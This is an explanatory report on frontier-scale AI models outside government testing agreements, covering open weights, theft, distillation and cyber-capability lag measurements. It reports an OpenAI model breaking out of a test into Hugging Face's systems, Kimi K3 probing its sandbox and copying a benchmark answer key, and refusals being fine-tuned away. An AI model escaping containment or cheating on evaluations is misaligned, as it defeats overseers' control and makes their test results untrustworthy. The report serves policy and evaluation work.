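# Frontier-scale AI models outside developer agreements, and whether their spread can be prevented

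## What developer agreements cover, and how models come to exist outside them

A developer agreement is an AI company's commitment, made to a government or in its own published policy, to test its models and keep safeguards on them. Safeguards stop or detect misuse, and include refusals learned in training, filters on requests and answers, account checks and monitoring. The US and British governments get much of their knowledge about the most capable systems through such agreements.

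Developer agreements apply only to the companies that signed them, and models of similar ability exist elsewhere. A frontier-scale model is no more than about a year behind the best models of its time in ability. An outside model is a frontier-scale model whose holder has no developer agreement. A government that judges the danger of AI from its signatories' test results therefore needs to know how many outside models exist and whether anyone can limit their number.

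### Weights and who controls them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, and anyone who has the finished file can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on machines it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model offers the file for download. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, considers the term imprecise because the developers do not usually release the training data or the code.

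Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where the company can log it, filter it or suspend the account behind it. If someone finds a weakness, the company can replace the model for all customers at once. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded model, which runs on somebody else's machine with no connection to the developer. A corrected version helps only if the holder chooses to install it. Deleting the original from the download site leaves existing copies intact, and any of them can be copied again. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the offender and go to court.

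The refusals are copied along with the file, but a holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that this sometimes takes only minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was correct, so the case is evidence that the refusals were gone, but only weak evidence of how much the model could help.

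A model's holder can also use their control over it for lawful purposes. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. According to Hall, those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

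### The agreements in force

American and British authorities rely on voluntary commitments, the most concrete of which are testing agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the American government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block.

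Google, Microsoft, and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. Meta was not among the five companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, as Fox Business reported in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. MacCarthy describes the British institute's findings on agents that ran on closed models from the two leading American developers, so its work extends beyond Microsoft.

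By November the American centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. White House involvement had also grown. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

A second, narrower American programme rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies must build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not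 authorise mandatory licensing. Its threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model with unusual skill in biology and ordinary skill in hacking would not qualify.

The administration finalised the framework for this programme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know only what people have told reporters about its terms. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) cites some of these people as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, might not.

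The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is broader and vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
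2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

The accord does not provide for a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore both comply and still produce results that can't be compared. Much of the accord is also still only planned. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

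Finally, companies make commitments of their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each level. Each policy covers the company's own models, and the company can rewrite it. In *AI #197*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has since announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic has taken further steps unilaterally.

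| Developer | CAISI testing agreement (May 2026) | Review under the June order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Expected | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Meta | No | Perhaps not; open-weight models exempt | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Open-weight models exempt | Yes |
| Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | Open-weight models exempt | No |

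### The exemption of August 2026

The exemptions in the table go back to a closed meeting on 4 August 2026, where White House officials told American AI companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing under the new framework, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the exemption covers open-weight models in general, and Ramkumar's sources confirmed that American ones are exempt. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities remain subject to testing. An exempt model might still come up for review after a leap in ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American media reports.

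None of these reports contains an official reason for the decision. The closest to one came from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who said at a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration that wants to contain security risks without rules so heavy that they make the United States lose the technology race to China. MacCarthy attributes the decision partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and he thinks the campaign against those restrictions achieved more than it aimed for by also winning an exemption from safety review.

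A voluntary programme of access before release works only if the developer chooses to take part, and a Chinese company has little reason to show an unreleased model to the National Security Agency. Once the weights are published, government testers can download them like anyone else, but by then a bad result can no longer delay the release.

The exemption appears to stand, as no report of a reversal had emerged by early December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models themselves. Testing before release was still voluntary that month, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cited Bloomberg. Because the framework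 is unpublished, however, an amendment could go unnoticed.

### Four channels

Outside models come into existence through publication, theft, distillation and independent training.

Publishing weights is the most visible way that models come to exist outside developer agreements. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and other Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish theirs. Open-weight models are already widely used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they received 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and that most of them were Chinese. That share is a poor guide to the whole market because it leaves out both companies that run open weights on their own machines and those that buy directly from a closed developer.

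Signatories also publish weights, and this is where it is easiest to misjudge which models the agreement covers. In August, Meta was planning to release the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2, and in September it signed the accord. Meta's promises do not bind people who download the weights. If one of them fine-tunes the refusals away, the altered copy is an outside model, even though a signatory built and tested the original. Most alterations are harmless and commercial. For example, Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. But removing refusals uses the same technique, and test results for the original do not automatically apply to the altered copy.

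A closed model can leave its developer's control if someone steals its weights. The filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. The thief can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, as with any open-weight model. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. The size of the weights offers little protection, since a 1.5-terabyte file fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes less than three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

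Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can do this without access to the original model's weights. It sends the closed model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which recreates some of the original's abilities at lower cost. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from American models in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of it.

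Independent training requires nothing from a signatory except, perhaps, published research. A developer with enough data, skilled staff and compute (the processing used to train or run a model) can build its own frontier-scale model, which counts as outside the agreements even if the developer doesn't publish the weights. Chips are the input governments have tried hardest to control. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, though nobody has said publicly how many. Bloomberg has separately reported an agreement that gives Moonshot use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba.

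A single model can come to exist outside developer agreements by several routes at once. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on its own computers, partly on the outputs of American models, and then published it. Blocking one of these routes would not necessarily have stopped the other two.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

On the scores in its model card, Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the model comes close to the leading closed models of mid-2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, each of which is a single weight. Moonshot released them in a format that uses 4 bits per parameter. Eight bits make a byte, so the storage needed is

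2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, the same calculation gives 5.6 terabytes. This figure is hypothetical because Moonshot released no separate 16-bit copy, according to the cloud vendor Thunder Compute. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, according to Yotta Labs (2026), another vendor. About half of the excess comes from the format, in which every block of 32 parameters shares an extra 8-bit scaling factor. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

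Storing the model's weights on disk is cheap, but to respond at a useful speed it needs them in the fast memory of specialised chips. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it uses only some of its specialised sub-networks for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 16 of 896, and about 104 billion parameters in all, less than 4 percent of the total. This greatly reduces computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other sub-networks.

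A single top-end server can run Kimi K3 for a modest number of users if its chips have enough memory. Yotta Labs considers a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips, or about 1.5 terabytes in total. The weights alone would fill that, leaving no room for the working memory that a conversation takes up. The firm estimates that the model needs about 2 terabytes and concludes, like Thunder Compute, that it requires several linked servers. However, the model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible, and eight of these, at up to 288 gigabytes each, provide about 2.3 terabytes. To serve the public at scale, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the hosting company Northflank. Moonshot has published no minimum.

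This rules out a private person with a home computer, but a medium-sized company, a university, a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent such a server. Ordinary users don't need their own, because any company with servers can host a published model and sell access to it, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes. Hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. A host may add filters and account checks, but people who run their own copy can leave them out. Fine-tuning a model of this size generally takes more hardware than running it. Only one group has to do it, though, because that group can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

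## Measuring how far outside models trail the leading closed ones

The scores that place Kimi K3 close to the leading closed models come from its own developer. Governments need an independent measure of the gap. Testers usually report it as a capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an outside model matching it. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model first becomes able to break into a company network today and the lag is six months, defenders have about six months before anyone can download a model with the same skill and strip out its refusals.

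### How to calculate a lag

1. Choose an ability that matters for harm, such as hacking, and a set of tasks that measures it.
2. Give open and closed models the same tasks, tools and budget.
3. Find the older closed model that the open model matches.
4. Count the months between the two releases.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) expresses the last two steps as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model matched or exceeded its score.

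For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In British tests it hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. The two releases were 131 days, or 4.3 months, apart.

An outside model's score rarely matches a closed model's exactly, and the rule for choosing a near match can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

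The scores are also uncertain. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI leniently treats an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the results. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would increase the average lag from four months to six.

To combine different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

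p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points, with 400 points standing for a tenfold increase in the odds of success. In its spring 2026 results, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. But the method puts all abilities on a single scale, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that doesn't accurately describe its ability at either.

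### UK AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI followed this procedure for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they were released.

The main test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen were suited to a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 to someone with one to three years in the field, 19 to someone with three to ten years, and eight to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.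 When UK AISI reran the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the open models matched the same closed models as before.

UK AISI also tested the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attacker starts with reconnaissance, then steals credentials, moves between machines and extracts data, and the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

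Here the open models did worse. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The study's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails on long attacks.

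UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark leans towards a general weakness, in which open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the pattern in the data is consistent with his view.

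The earlier lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI measured it internally and did not publish detailed results, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing comes from better open models and how much from the choice of models.

A lag measured in months also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised rates, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. An attacker could buy about 70 full DeepSeek runs on the network for the price of one Opus run, which partly makes up for a lower success rate. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

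### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and before it published the weights, the British and American institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They relied mainly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary programs on the victim's machine.

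| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The score for the American models and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reproduces the institutes' charts. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking so far, but it failed at every attempt to take full control, the outcome an attacker most wants.

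The institutes did not convert the scores into months, but a lower bound can be estimated from an earlier CAISI report, in which GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 twelve weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so Kimi K3's lag in writing exploits was probably longer than twelve weeks. However, the two scores come from separate rounds of testing, and GLM-5.2's score rose by three points between them.

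Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the result proves that the model can complete the attack but gives little information about how often. If the true rate were 10 percent and the attempts were independent, 22 tries would give an attacker a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). On a real network the first failures might alert someone, whereas the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

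Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes call their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### How Kimi K3 left a test environment

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which a model can act without reaching other systems. Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test independently, using sandbox software that UK AISI gives away free, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It is therefore wrong, or at least misleading, to say that the sandbox belonged to the British government, as those outlets did, or to place the test in the United Kingdom, as the AI-generated entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*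 does in the OECD's incident database.

Frontier was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend a system. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that someone had mistakenly left the sandbox connected to the internet. Kimi K3 probed the sandbox and found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution. It did not break through any barrier or enter anyone else's system.

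Frontier blames the model's missing guardrails, while UK AISI blames the tester's configuration, according to *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026). Both can be right. Containment failed because of the open connection, and it would have failed with any model that looked for a way out. Taking the answers was Kimi K3's own behaviour, and everyone who downloads the model gets that behaviour too. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different incident, on 28 July, which arose during the institute's own cyber testing.

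The main measurement problem is that a model with the answer key gets a score it did not earn. If testers look only at final answers, an open model that copies them from the key will seem to have caught up with the leading closed models. Frontier recommends that testers block network access by default and check what the model did to reach its answers.

### Why the estimates differ

Other organisations have published lags for the same period. Epoch AI keeps a running list in *Open-weight models*. In October its researchers added a separate figure for hacking, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's September estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The nine-month figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in November. The most recent measurement is from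 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* CAISI (2026) measured the lag in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and again in July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
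| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September, in Tom's Hardware | General | Chinese models | 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | General | Chinese models | Up to 9 months (projection) |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

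For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the closed models it matched, and the months follow from the release dates.

The nine-month figure is a projection by Tom's Hardware, which reasons that the gap could grow to that length if American developers' defences against distillation further hold back Chinese developers, who are also having trouble getting chips. Nobody had measured a gap of that size in November. The same article gives Mozilla's September estimate as three to six months, while the earlier headline gave it as four. Mozilla also published a *State of Open Source AI* report that put the gap at 3 percent of performance, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

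When a test is easy for both models, the gap in percentage points can badly understate how far one trails the other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 92.9 percent in CAISI's tests. The two look almost equal because both are close to the maximum score. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1 percent.

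The choice of tests explains much of the remaining variation in estimates, as four figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro from the same few months show. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, the model matched closed models about two months older. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, found that it matched GPT-5, which is eight months older. UK AISI measured a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a simulated network.

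An outside model may trail the closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, or by less. GLM-5.2 was closer to them in hacking, by CAISI's measure. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was further behind in hacking. CAISI found that it slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, scoring 93.1 percent against 91.8, but on two hacking benchmarks it fell short even of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old by then. Hacking ability therefore has to be measured separately, and the same presumably holds for biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber study.

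Estimates also move when closed developers change what models can do. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, made the old tests too easy in September 2024 and forced testers to pick harder ones. Each new set of tests changes the measured gap. The tests changed again in the autumn of 2026, when Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used intelligence index, revised its method. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware. In June the best closed and open models had scored 60 and 51. The gap doubled from 9 points to 18, but some of the increase comes from the new tests.

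### Where a lag figure goes wrong

Testers may fail to get the best out of a model. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, includes finding good instructions, supplying suitable tools and allowing enough attempts. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model's scores dropped by 5 to 10 percent. UK AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A motivated attacker, by contrast, can spend months on one model and fine-tune it for a single purpose. Weak elicitation of the open model makes the lag look longer than it is, and for a defender that error is more dangerous than underestimating the lag.

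Measuring the lag with a single benchmark can produce almost any answer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports results for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, which would suggest no lag. But GLM-5.3 trailed by 54.4 to 78.0 percent on ExploitBench, and in a six-hour test of attack building it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through the lags on one index and found that they would reach zero on that date, but warned that one benchmark does not give the whole picture. Raschka's measurement of 93 days carries the same date.

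CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their filters off, which is the right comparison for estimating when their capabilities will become available without safeguards. But a criminal today can use the closed models only with filters on, so an open model without filters may already be more useful to them, even if it is several months behind. The published lag does not show whether this is so, and testers would also have to run the closed models with safeguards on to find out.

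Distillation can raise a model's general scores more than its dangerous abilities. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's uneven results, if Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers as Kratsios alleges. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a set of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little exploit writing. Kimi K3 would also show this pattern if Moonshot had simply put less effort into training it to hack. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which Clark suspects happened with Kimi K3. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen. For either reason, lags estimated from public general benchmarks are probably too short.

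The lags in the table cover only models that testers could access. A stolen copy of a closed model has no lag on the day of the theft, and the figures omit strong models that a company or government trains and keeps private. Even models that become public can be restricted to a few users at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first planned to give only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The lag therefore measures how soon the general public gets an ability, and the best-equipped outsiders may have it sooner.

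### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. It and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench and 65.6 percent on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 21.4 and 39.3 percent on the same two tests.

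An open-weight model would reach this level in August 2026 if the lag is four months, in November if it is seven, and in January 2027 if it is nine.

In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview in exploit writing. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, less than three points below Mythos Preview. If the two scores are comparable, the four-month prediction was nearly exact for this one skill. But they may not be comparable, because Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, and DeepSeek's case shows that a developer's figures can be much more favorable than CAISI's.

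Epoch AI's October figure, which uses a broader measure of hacking, is less favourable to GLM-5.3. It puts the lag at six to seven months. Counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, that gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Even counted back from the figure's publication, it gives only March or April. On this measure, the best open-weight model had probably not passed Mythos Preview by mid-October.

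It could still do real damage. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A victim would only have had to click once. As in ExploitBench, the model started from a known fix, but the target was a current browser that people use.

By early December the seven-month date had passed, but the nine-month date was still ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the leading open-weight model in general ability, but that doesn't establish whether it or any other open model hacks as well as Mythos Preview. UK AISI had warned in July that its estimate of 4 to 7 months could not predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as April's. The evidence since then is mixed. The lag is about four months for exploit writing, if Z.ai's score holds up, and longer for hacking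 as a whole. A defender who worries mainly about attacks on unpatched software should plan with the shorter figure, because exploit writing is the only skill an attacker needs for them.

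## How outside models change what a risk assessment can show

Suppose a government tests a signatory's new model in June and finds that it can attack company networks, but that its safeguards reliably stop customers from using it that way. Both findings may still hold in December. But with outside models four to seven months behind, one may be able to attack networks equally well by then. That would make the public less safe, even though the signatory's model is as safe as before.

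### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A regulator who reads a good test result can conclude that the model is safe in the form its developer offers, or, more broadly, that the public is safe from models with that level of ability. The broader conclusion depends on every other model of similar ability, including models the regulator has never tested.

An assessment usually has four parts, and they support the two claims unequally.

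| Part of the assessment | Evidence that the model is safe as deployed | Evidence that the public is safe from that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: what the model can do with its safeguards off | Strong if the ability is low | Strong if the ability is low, until a more capable model appears |
| Safeguards: how hard it is to get past refusals and filters | Strong | Only while no equal model exists without them |
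| Monitoring: whether the developer notices misuse | Strong for the developer's own customers | None for users of other models |
| Response: what happens after someone finds misuse | Strong if the developer can suspend accounts and replace the model | Only for measures that work against any model, such as patching software |

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* treats a model's ability as the upper limit of the threat. Within that limit, the harm depends on what the model will do and for whom. A low ability score is therefore the most useful result a regulator can get, because it applies equally to an outside model of the same strength. A finding that no model at this level can help anyone make a pathogen, for example, holds regardless of who has the weights.

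Developers are finding it harder to rule out that their models are dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who argued before the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can prove that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

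When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, it relies on safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did this in 2025, when their tests left open whether new models could help someone create biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Those safeguards protect the public only as long as no one can get the same ability from a model without them. The report divides protection into four layers. The first three are training, controls at deployment and monitoring afterwards, which all depend on whoever trains or hosts the model. The fourth is society's capacity to resist and recover from harm, which works whichever model an attacker uses.

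### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 0.1 percent a year while every model with the necessary ability is behind safeguards, and 2 percent a year once people can get an equal model without them. If that model appears after m months, the risk in the first year is approximately

0.1% × m/12 + 2% × (12 − m)/12.

| Equal model without safeguards appears | Risk in the first year | Risk over two years |
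|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| After 9 months | 0.58% | 2.58% |
| After 6 months | 1.05% | 3.05% |
| After 4 months | 1.37% | 3.37% |
| On the first day | 2.00% | 4.00% |

A regulator who used only the signatory's assessment would put the first-year risk at 0.1 percent, which is too low by a factor of almost 14 if the lag is four months. From the second year on, the risk is higher, at 2 percent a year whatever the lag was (second column of figures).

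Under this formula, delaying the outside model by one more month would reduce risk more than making the signatory's safeguards ten times better. With a four-month lag, the first-year risk is 1.37 percent. The better safeguards would cut the risk behind them to 0.01 percent a year, but lower the first-year risk only to 1.34 percent. The extra month of delay would lower it to 1.21 percent. The existing safeguards are still worth having, since without them the first-year risk would be 2 percent.

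The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the outside model is equally useful and that attackers can switch to it the day it appears. If they need two months to set it up, a lag of four months has the same effect as one of six, and the first-year risk is 1.05 percent. If defenders use the lag to halve the risk from an unrestricted model to 1 percent a year, the four-month figure drops to 0.70 percent. The example also assumes a constant monthly risk, but attackers might do most of their damage in the first weeks, before organisations have patched the weaknesses the new model can find.

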